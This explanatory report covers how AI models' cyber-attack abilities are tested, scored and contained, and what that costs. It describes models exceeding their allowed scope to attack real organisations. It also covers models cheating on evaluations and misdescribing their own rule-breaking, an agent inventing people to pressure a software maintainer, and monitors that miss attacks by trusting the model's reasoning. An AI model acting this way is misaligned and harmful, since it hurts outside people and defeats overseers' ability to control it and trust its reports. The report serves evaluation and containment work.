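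Evaluators can also test agents on a live network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2026) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. A live network is the most realistic setting, and testing both groups on it allows a direct comparison between agents and people. But evaluators can't reset a working university's network between attempts, and a mistake by an agent could disrupt real users. Live networks are therefore better for occasional checks than for comparing every new model.

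### Who checks the results

Irregular designs, runs and scores FrontierCyber, and reports the results. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's account of a fault in one of its test environments, calls the AI developers its "customers", so the companies whose models it tests also pay it. Irregular waited to publish that account until its customers had commented publicly, "out of respect for their respective processes". The account covered an incident, not test scores, but it shows that customers can influence when the public hears from Irregular.

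It is hard to say which way this would bias the scores. A developer may want a low score to show its model is safe to release, or a high one to show it is powerful. Irregular benefits if its benchmark looks difficult and continues to show differences between new models. The Astra report doesn't look softened, since it says offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. A more likely problem is that outsiders can't see the choices behind the numbers, such as which products went into each band.

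Product makers can confirm the flaws that Irregular reports to them, but not the failure rates or the difficulty bands. Their public notices will eventually let others confirm the flaws too. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the same two models on Zero Energy, where Astra again did better. This independently supports the ranking but not the percentages.

OpenAI's in-house tests also produced similar results. In one set of 22 challenges, nearly all based on previously unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. However, OpenAI is not an independent evaluator. Developers have also adopted Irregular's methods. For example, Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* says that Anthropic used SOLVE in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. A weakness in such a method could therefore affect a developer's results as well as Irregular's.

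No outside body appears to have rerun FrontierCyber. Irregular promised a fuller report on its scoring, results and disclosures in June, but none seems to have appeared by early December. It was more open with SOLVE, publishing the scores of all 16 contest challenges and a calculator others could use to check them. It could likewise release FrontierCyber challenges once the products' makers have fixed the flaws. For challenges that must stay private, AISI could rerun a random sample and publish how often its results match Irregular's.

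## Running and scoring the attempts

Differences in tools and resources may partly explain why OpenAI and Irregular reached different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra. Testers have to choose a model version, a scaffold, a token budget and the number of attempts, and decide whether to leave the safeguards on and when to stop. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

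### Model version and safeguards

Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the first on both of AISI's ranges, and AISI then warned that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do. Evaluators who test a model before its release should therefore record the exact version, since the public may get a different one.

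Whether to leave the safeguards on depends on what the evaluators want to know. If Pellworth Freight wants to find out whether a criminal with an ordinary account could use a model against it, the safeguards should stay on. A government may want to know what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards, and should then test with them off. AISI can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, because developers treat it as a trusted testing partner. It ran the Zero Energy tests without safeguards.

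Testers without that access may end up measuring refusals. The consultancy Booz Allen ranks models by their attack skills, and its October update reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks where the firm lacked specially authorised accounts (Booz Allen, 2026). The ranking marks such models with an asterisk because their scores don't show what they could do without the refusals. Carrying out an attack makes up half of the overall score, so if a refusal counts as zero, a model that refuses can't score above 50 out of 100, however capable it is.

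Refusals can depend on the wording of a task or on the variant of the model. In Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), OpenAI's general model refused a task that required stealth, while a variant tuned for cyber work carried it out. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow tasks, AISI got past the refusal by retrying a few times. Retrying is reasonable in a test of capability, but evaluators should report the number of refusals, because a model that needs three requests is slightly harder to misuse than one that agrees at once.

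A refusal or a broken tool can make a capable model score zero, so evaluators have to read the records of the runs to tell these cases from real failures. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records that found all three.

### What the scaffold adds

Booz Allen's September ranking covers 18 American and Chinese models. Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued one command at a time, without a menu of tools or other scaffolding, because the firm wanted to measure the model alone. The firm averaged two scores out of 100, one for finding flaws in finished programs and one for how far the model got through an attack on a defended company network. The second score was based on network traffic and security logs, so a model got no credit for progress it only claimed.

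Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, compared with 49 for Grok-4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. But Booz Allen reports that "Claude Sonnet" "rivaled" Mythos when it paired the model with an attack scaffold. The Next Web identifies this as the model ranked 15th, which fits, since Sonnet 5 is the only Sonnet model in the ranking.

If that is right, the scaffold mattered more than the gap between first and 15th place. But this is the report's least documented result. Booz Allen doesn't give Sonnet's score with the scaffold or the number of runs, and it describes the scaffold only in general remarks about tools, memory and feedback. It calls this sort of engineering inexpensive and widely available but doesn't give a price.

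It is also unclear which of Sonnet's two scores improved. The passage is about carrying out attacks, where Sonnet scored 27 and Mythos 86. Sonnet scored zero for finding flaws. If the scaffold raised Sonnet's attack score to 86 and left its flaw-finding score at zero, its overall score would be 43, which would put it fourth. The Next Web's headline that the software "erased" the ranking therefore goes further than the published evidence.

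A proper test of the scaffold would run each of the two models with and without it. Booz Allen gives scores for both models without the scaffold, but only describes in words how Sonnet did with it. It reports no result for Mythos with the same scaffold, which might have outperformed Sonnet again. The firm also sells cyber defence and recommends more of it, so it has some interest in a finding that cheap software makes weak models dangerous. The finding is still plausible, because AISI has also raised a model's success rate by improving its scaffold, though by much less.

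The original report also differs from the press coverage on two points. Booz Allen lists four models that took full control of the network, whereas The Next Web says that only Mythos reached the end of the attack. Mythos stood out because it succeeded on every attempt that started with a stolen login and was the only model to succeed without one. Booz Allen also reports that Anthropic's frontier models identified a genuine flaw, and that Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The press coverage omits this and reports only that nine models all scored zero on the flaw. Anthropic's frontier models were presumably not among those nine.

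For AISI's long runs, the scaffold also has to manage the model's memory. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, far less than an attempt of 50 million tokens contains. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a tool condensed the earlier part of the record so that the model could keep going. Without something like this, a large token budget would be of little use, and evaluators might blame the model for forgetting what it had done. AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

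Evaluators can either give every model the same simple scaffold, which makes comparisons easier but underestimates what a determined attacker could do, or tune a scaffold for each model to get closer to its best performance. AISI mostly does the first. It didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models it tested in 2026, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

### Why a failure depends on the token budget

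AISI gives a model 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow task when it wants to compare results over time, and 100 million for each attempt at a range. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. It was still getting further as it approached the limit, and AISI expected it to improve with a larger budget, which might have produced more completions.

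On AISI's narrow tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. Testing with a small budget can therefore badly underestimate a model's ability, but measuring that ability exactly soon becomes impractical.

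A tight token limit affects longer tasks most. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, but the institute gave two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, only 10 million each. Those models would very probably have failed anyway, but the test couldn't have shown that they were able to finish. An accurate report would give their result as not finishing within 10 million tokens, and would use the number of steps they completed to show how weak they were.

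How evaluators divide the tokens also matters. With 100 million tokens, they can make one long attempt or ten attempts of 10 million each. Ten short attempts may work better on a puzzle that the agent solves only if it happens to start with the right idea. All ten would probably fail on The Last Ones, because none would be long enough to reach the end.

Extra tokens help most when the agent can check its own work. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions where such feedback is weak or absent, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where the agent rebuilds existing software and can test the result, one recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not. Attacks on a range seem much closer to MirrorCode, because the agent can test whether an attack succeeds.

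A small token budget can be enough to compare models of similar quality. When AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, it found the same matches at 2.5 million tokens as at 50 million, even though the larger test also used more tasks. This result doesn't extend to comparisons across generations, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit can understate the gap between them.

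Irregular suggests choosing a limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at the Pellworth range. With a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, it succeeds four times and uses 400 million tokens, or 100 million per success. With a limit of 100 million, it succeeds five times but uses 690 million, or 138 million per success, so the lower limit uses fewer tokens per success.

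This is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost a criminal who wants value for money. It is less suitable for finding the most a model can do, because the lower limit misses the fifth success, which a hostile state might be willing to pay for. AISI is working on a different rule, the "minimum informative budget", which it finds by checking whether extra tokens still allow a model to solve harder tasks. That rule is better for a safety test if the evaluators can afford it.

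### How much ten attempts can show

Agents make different choices on each attempt, so a model that fails once may succeed the next time. Evaluators usually express the resulting uncertainty about its success rate as a 95% interval. For three successes in ten attempts, the lower end is the true success rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. This "exact" interval suits small samples because it doesn't rely on an approximation.

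| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals are wide. Mythos Preview's first result is compatible with a model that rarely completes The Last Ones and with one that usually does. (The lower limit for 12 out of 12 is 74% here, rather than the 78% mentioned earlier for the same result, because a two-sided interval sets aside 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.)

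The results support the claim that the newer Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at completing The Last Ones. Their intervals overlap slightly, but if the models were equally good, one of them would get all six successes only about one time in a hundred. The results don't show that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the first version or GPT-5.5, which each succeeded in three of ten attempts, because equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

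The first version of Mythos Preview completed the range three times and Opus 4.6 never did. That alone is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the better model, because two equally good models would produce a three-to-nothing split about one time in five. The average number of steps, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is some further evidence. AISI's claim that Mythos Preview was the first to complete the range still holds, because one verified completion is enough to establish it.

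Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so their success rates can't show which is better. Both were clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol made only three attempts.

Booz Allen repeated each test but doesn't say how many times. It calls Mythos "100% capable" of a full attack because the model succeeded on every attempt that began with a stolen login. If there were only three such attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 29%. Small gaps in the ranking, such as the two points between fourth and seventh place, are also hard to interpret without the number of runs.

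Evaluators would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take more than 4 billion tokens for each model.

None of these intervals accounts for the effect of a tight budget or a poor scaffold. If every attempt stops too early, running 1,000 of them will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be too low.

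### When to stop

Evaluators can save money by stopping once they have learnt enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that updates the range of plausible success rates as results come in. It stops testing when the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end.

The tool can stop repeating one task while continuing with others, or stop a whole group of tasks. To decide whether to stop a group, it combines results across tasks while allowing for differences in their difficulty. It is more cautious about stopping if the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a single rare success may be the most important result of a safety test. It also records why it stopped each time.

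In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch tested the method on an evaluation with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. The method removed 57% to 97% of the 2,000 planned runs without changing the overall conclusions, so the shortest version needed about 60 runs. These tests used public benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and did not include cyber ranges.

The tool would probably save much less on a range. Evaluators would need nearly 100 attempts to estimate a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, so a test with only ten planned attempts would usually have none to cut. A range is also a single task, so the tool couldn't combine its result with those of 199 other tasks. It seems more useful for a large suite of puzzles, where it could save money for more attempts at the ranges.

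Simpler stopping rules carry more risk. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its Inspect testing software, mentions skipping the remaining attempts at a task after several consistent results. If evaluators stop after five straight failures, they will record a success rate of zero about a third of the time for a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts.

Teams should also choose the stopping rule before the first attempt. A team that stops as soon as a model succeeds will tend to report too high a success rate. AISI suggests trying optstop on finished evaluations first, then running it alongside a full test without letting it stop the test, before relying on it.

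Some attempts stop for reasons unrelated to the model. If AISI had counted GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy as a failure, the interval would run from 62% to almost 100%. Excluding the run is fair if the interruption was unrelated to the agent's actions. It would be harder to justify excluding a run that crashed because the agent had overloaded the network.

### Three scores from the same attempts

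Results on The Last Ones can be reported as the share of attempts completed, the average number of steps completed, or the number of steps completed in the best run. For the first version of Mythos Preview, these were 30%, 22 and all 32.

The completion rate best measures how reliably a model can carry out the whole attack. It can't distinguish between models that never finish, so the average number of steps completed is more informative for them. But an average can hide large differences between attempts. The best run shows what the model can do at least once, which matters because an attacker may be able to try again.

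The best run also improves with the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 79% chance in 15. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, some models had ten attempts with the full budget and others had five. Evaluators should only compare best runs from the same number of attempts.

Booz Allen's ranking shows that the choice of score can change which model comes out ahead. Its table lists the stage each model reached, apparently in its best run, next to a score for overall progress through the attack. GLM-5.2 took control of the network, while Claude Opus 4.8 never got beyond stealing logins. Yet Opus 4.8 has the higher progress score, 50 against 47, probably because it was more consistent in the early stages. GLM-5.2's result should matter more to a company worried about one disastrous breach.

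### Runs that break the rules

A model can also get a high score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach the goal by a route the task should not allow, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI published its findings for five models in July 2026, and The Decoder reports how often those models tried to cheat in cyber tests.

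| Model | Runs with attempted rule-breaking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum rates, because AISI used another language model to find the cases and it may have missed some. If each model had about 475 runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably too large to be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be chance. This assumes the runs were independent, but 475 runs would fit five attempts at each of 95 tasks, in which case a few tasks with tempting shortcuts could account for many of the cases.

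An attempt to break the rules doesn't necessarily change the score. AISI says that people review the records before it publishes any capability result, and that to the best of its knowledge no model has successfully cheated in those results. The American institute, CAISI, searched its past records for successful cheating. According to NIST, at least 0.3% of runs on the public Cybench puzzles and at least 4.8% on an internal benchmark succeeded through cheating. If a model succeeded in 24% of its runs on the internal benchmark, and 4.8% of its runs succeeded through cheating, then cheating would account for a fifth of its successes.

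Asking the model what it did is not a reliable check. In AISI's study, the models described their rule-breaking as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Their written reasoning was little more reliable. Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cases. Evaluators therefore need to examine the actions directly. AISI has released a tool called Transect, which it says lets evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

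Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks and succeeds in 60. It broke the rules in 12 attempts, of which eight succeeded only because of the shortcut and the other four failed. Counting all 60 successes gives a success rate of 60%. Treating the eight as failures gives 52%. Leaving out all 12 attempts gives 52 out of 88, or 59%, which is close to the original score.

The 52% figure is the best main score because it counts only successes that the evaluators can accept. Leaving out the 12 attempts is worse, since models may be more likely to look for shortcuts on tasks they can't otherwise solve, so removing those attempts could inflate the score. But 52% may be slightly too low, because a model that found a shortcut might have solved the task properly without it. The evaluators should close the loophole and rerun those attempts if they can. If a model tried something forbidden but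 then succeeded by an acceptable route, its success should count, with a note about the forbidden action.

This is harder on a range with no planted path, because there is no intended solution to compare with. AISI counted the Zero Energy runs as successes despite the router error, which seems right if nothing in the instructions ruled out that route. The written rules for such a range have to state exactly which machines and actions are out of bounds, or evaluators will decide what was allowed after seeing who benefits.

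A lower score after this correction is only partly reassuring about real attacks, because a criminal wouldn't care whether the model had followed the rules of a test. The corrected score better reflects the skill the test was designed to measure. The rule-breaking rate is a separate warning about how the model behaves when it has powerful tools.

### What a report should state

AISI has asked evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, which not all of them do. Those limits are only part of what readers need. To interpret a score or compare it with another, they should be able to find:

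- the exact version of the model, its settings, the date of the test and whether the public can use that version
- which safeguards were on, how often the model refused and how the evaluators counted refusals
- the scaffold, including its tools, memory, helper agents and internet access, and any human help
- the limits on each attempt, and whether results were still improving when the agent reached them
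- the agent's starting position, its objective and every known difference between the planned range and the one it attacked
- how many attempts the evaluators planned, started and completed, with a reason for each one they left out
- the rule for stopping, and whether they chose it before the first attempt
- the outcome of every attempt, including the steps completed and tokens used, with an interval for the success rate
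- how many attempts broke the rules, how the evaluators looked for them, and the score with and without those successes
- the result of at least one older model under the same conditions

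## Keeping the test away from real systems

An agent in a cyber range has attack tools, an objective and many hours to work. If it can also reach the internet, it may use those tools against people who have nothing to do with the test. This happened several times in 2026, in tests that Irregular built for three AI developers and in one that AISI ran.

### The argument over internet access

Real attackers look things up and download tools as they go. An agent without internet access has only what the evaluators installed, so it may fail only because a tool is missing. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because a less realistic test is less useful for preventing misuse after a model is released. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute left internet access on in the test that went wrong so that agents could download the tools they needed, as a capable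 human attacker would.

Offline testing is meant to protect outsiders, who never agreed to take part, from models whose safeguards evaluators usually switch off for these tests. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to run cyber tests offline by default and to treat internet access as an exception.

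Evaluators can get much of the realism they need without internet access by copying tools and manuals into the range beforehand. Allowing access only to approved websites is a weaker solution. The list would probably include GitHub, where programmers share code, because many security tools are there. But AISI's agents did much of their unauthorised work on GitHub, so the controls would have to let an agent download files without letting it post anything.

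Evaluators can also simulate the internet. AISI did this in a September test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, without touching a live system. AISI said the main limitation was that the model might have detected the simulation and behaved differently. This is a serious problem for tests of behavior but less so for tests of skill, because a model that detects the simulation can still complete the tasks. Working offline therefore seems the right default for most capability tests.

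Taking a test offline does not always keep models away from real systems. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a supposedly isolated internal test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How a fictional target led to real ones

One of Irregular's scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. The engineers invented a company name and gave it to the models with the internal addresses of the simulated target. Irregular's background check had missed a real domain with the same name, and the test machines could reach the internet. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a few they attacked the real site.

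Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four test runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Anthropic's other incidents didn't depend on that coincidence. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

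OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models also attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name. Meta was the third developer affected. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, Irregular told the BBC that Meta's incident came from the "exact same" fault in the test environment.

The accounts seem to disagree about whether anyone intended the models to have internet access. Irregular says in its post that the access was unintentional, but also defends such access as sometimes necessary. Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, based on an interview with Irregular co-founder Omer Nevo, says such access is sometimes deliberate. OpenAI says its tests were meant to be isolated. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection.

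These accounts are consistent if Irregular allowed internet access in some tests and it was also available by mistake in others that should have been offline. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, which supports this reading. It is still unclear whether somebody chose the wrong setting or the companies had different ideas of what the setting should be. A technical check would catch a wrong setting, but the companies would need a written agreement to prevent a misunderstanding about what it should be.

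Irregular also says all the disclosures trace back to one issue in "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The shared issue could be the open connection, but not the company name.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular gave no total, only phrases such as "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the outlet that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He also objected that Irregular's post had no dates or measures that outsiders could check.

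The criticism is mostly fair. Public disclosures add up to at least six incidents, four from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Meta, though some may have involved the same website. Irregular hasn't given a total, so outsiders can't tell whether there were more. The Record goes too far in saying that Irregular didn't state whether it had notified affected third parties. The version on Irregular's website says that it made sure they were told.

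### AISI's deliberate access

AISI's incident happened during a comparison of two ranges that covered seven models and 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

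The agents used a connection AISI had given them and didn't break out of their sandbox, the closed-off environment that separates them from AISI's other systems. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

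AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had no monitoring specific to the test. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

### Why the published rates differ

| Source | Published rate | What counts as a case | Runs included |
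|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 of 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500) | The model got into a real organisation's systems | Evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access |
| Irregular | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | An "incident", not defined further | "Advanced simulations", number not published |
| AISI | 10 of 122 (about 1 in 12) | Any unauthorised action against real people or organisations, even a failed one | Runs of one evaluation with internet access on |

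AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the tests were, because the organisations counted different things. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations. By Anthropic's definition, AISI's total might have been close to zero.

The denominators differ as well. All of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic reviewed every run in which Claude might have had it. The overall rate is roughly:

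share of runs with open access × share of those runs in which the agent attacks an outsider

All the runs in AISI's test had open access. Nobody has published the share of Anthropic's 141,006 runs that did. If only 73 of them had open access, six cases would give the same rate as in AISI's test.

The choice of model matters too. AISI's ten cases came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

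Anthropic's count rose from six runs to seven when it found the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, but these included training runs and many tests unrelated to cyber security, so dividing seven by 481 million would not measure the risk of a cyber test.

Even a low incident rate can be too high for a large testing programme. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release. At one incident per 10,000 runs, a programme of 5,000 runs has a 39% chance of at least one incident, and a programme of 20,000 has an 86% chance.

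### What the evaluators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. With support from the NCSC, the institute had tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. Under the plan it set out in August, staff have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. The monitoring can flag or block actions outside the permitted scope, and extra checks confirm that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

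Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It says it is expanding human review of what models do, setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and working on clearer records of each test's set-up. Semafor reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. That goes further than Irregular's published post, in which the company still argues for controlled access. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company gave few details of the fixes it had already made.

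### Before the run

The builders of the Pellworth Freight range should start by checking every name in it, including email domains and any software package that a fictional document mentions. They can compare these with real domains, company registers and software registries. They should repeat the check before each round of tests, because somebody may have registered a matching domain since the last round. Web addresses ending in ".test" are safer because the internet's naming rules reserve them for testing, but they make the simulation easier to recognise.

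Somebody who didn't build the range should then verify its isolation. That person can use the agent's starting machine on every copy of the range to try to contact an outside server that the evaluators own. Every attempt should fail. The router error that AISI missed in Zero Energy showed that reading the configuration isn't enough. Anthropic advises allowing only one outside connection, to the model's own service. It also asks testers to have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

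Anthropic wants testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task often look for a way around it. Testers can confirm this only if the test has a planted path or a known flaw, so tests without one need stricter isolation. Testers should also tell the agent in the instructions that there may be no solution and that it is free to stop.

The rest of the instructions should state the agent's true limits. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the first wording still applies, but the second is false and gives the agent a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation.

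Clear instructions help, but they don't replace isolation. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In AISI's simulated test, Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets after the institute rewrote the instructions to rule them out.

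### During the run

Monitoring is difficult because an agent in a cyber test is supposed to behave like an attacker. Irregular says that existing tools flag legitimate actions along with dangerous ones, and that its incidents usually came after hundreds of steps. Monitors can avoid much of this problem by checking where a connection goes, regardless of the agent's purpose. In an offline range, any attempt to contact an outside address is a reason to stop the test.

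Monitors that rely on the model's written reasoning are less dependable. Anthropic tested one on its incidents and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught these behaviours reliably. Its classifier for escape attempts and unexpected internet access blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

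Evaluators should set stop rules like these in advance rather than rely on the model to stop itself. Anthropic's research model ended its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most reruns started from earlier points. The agent also needs a working way to abandon the task, which the early Opus 4.6 apparently lacked.

Testers also need a rule for answering a model's requests for permission. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. It would be safer to pause the run until a person answers, or to refuse automatically.

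### After the run

An evaluator who discovers a fault months later has to work out which past runs it affected. A commentary in SC Media recommends a dated record of every run, with the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and a reference to the stored evidence. Evaluators should also store the result of the isolation check, because a record of the intended network setting would have listed Irregular's faulty tests as offline.

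Without such records, a review can miss incidents. In its own review, Anthropic used AI agents to search for runs that might have had internet access, and the agents missed the group of runs containing the fourth incident. Staff found that group only while collecting transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently.

The people whose systems an agent attacked should be told first, since they may not know about the attack. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

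The evaluator's other customers also need to be told about a fault. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. SC Media's commentary proposes a contract term that would require the evaluator to notify every customer whose runs used the faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The contract should also set a deadline. AISI detected its incident on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August, the day before it published its report.

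## What it costs to build, run and replace a simulation

Better containment makes a test more expensive, mainly because people have to check the isolation and watch the runs. Salaries probably make up most of the other costs too. Evaluators often publish what they spend on model use, but that is a small part of the total.

### Building the range

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range for testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Irregular published the design of FrontierCyber six months after starting work on it. Neither duration comes with a team size, so they can't be converted directly into costs.

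Suppose five people spend five months building the Pellworth Freight range, and each costs £10,000 a month. The build then costs £250,000, or about £42,000 for each month of use if the range can tell the best models apart for six months. Twelve attempts at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, would add roughly $2,000, less than 1% of the build cost.

Six months may be optimistic. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, so it stopped being a useful test of the very best models after one round.

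Builders also pay for outside help. SpecterOps, which worked on AISI's ranges, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom designs and managed hosting on its page *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, which has a contact form instead of prices. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy may have cost AISI little because both organisations are part of the British government, but a private builder would have to pay for that expertise.

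The table below adds the other costs of the Pellworth range. Every amount in the last column is illustrative. Specialists cost £500 a day (£10,000 over 20 working days), and hosting costs $4 an hour for each copy of a 20-machine network.

| Cost | Public information | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|---|
| Design labour | Five months for Zero Energy, six for FrontierCyber | £250,000 |
| Outside experts | SpecterOps lists services but no prices | £20,000 for 40 days |
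| Hosting | Suppliers advertise it without prices | $740 for 12 runs of 15.4 hours |
| Human baselines | AISI's estimate for The Last Ones is 20 hours, with no fee | £3,750 for three people at 20 hours each |
| Containment | Part of Zero Energy's five months, with no separate figure | £83,000 of lost use if a fault stops testing for two months |
| Model use | $168 for a median GPT-6.2 Astra run | $2,000 for 12 runs |
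| Expert review | Irregular describes the work but gives no price | £6,000 at one day per run |
| Replacement | AISI is reworking Zero Energy, with no published cost | £250,000 for a new range |

On these numbers, design labour is nearly 90% of the cost of building the range and using it once, excluding the pause and the replacement. The table includes the pause because AISI's incident in July halted its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. A range with a six-month life would lose a third of its value in that time, so checking isolation beforehand can easily save more than it costs.

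Tests on real products have different costs. For FrontierCyber, Irregular needed racks of physical devices, a way to reset them after each run, and instruments to record what the agent did. A team can copy a virtual network as often as it likes, but it must own a separate phone for each one it wants to attack at the same time.

### Keeping a usable range available

An evaluator that always wants a range hard enough for the newest models must keep paying a team to build new ones. In the Pellworth example, one team can just keep up, because each range takes five months to build and lasts six. The team costs £50,000 a month, or £600,000 a year. If models improve faster and each range lasts only three months, one team is no longer enough, and the build cost per month of use rises to £83,000.

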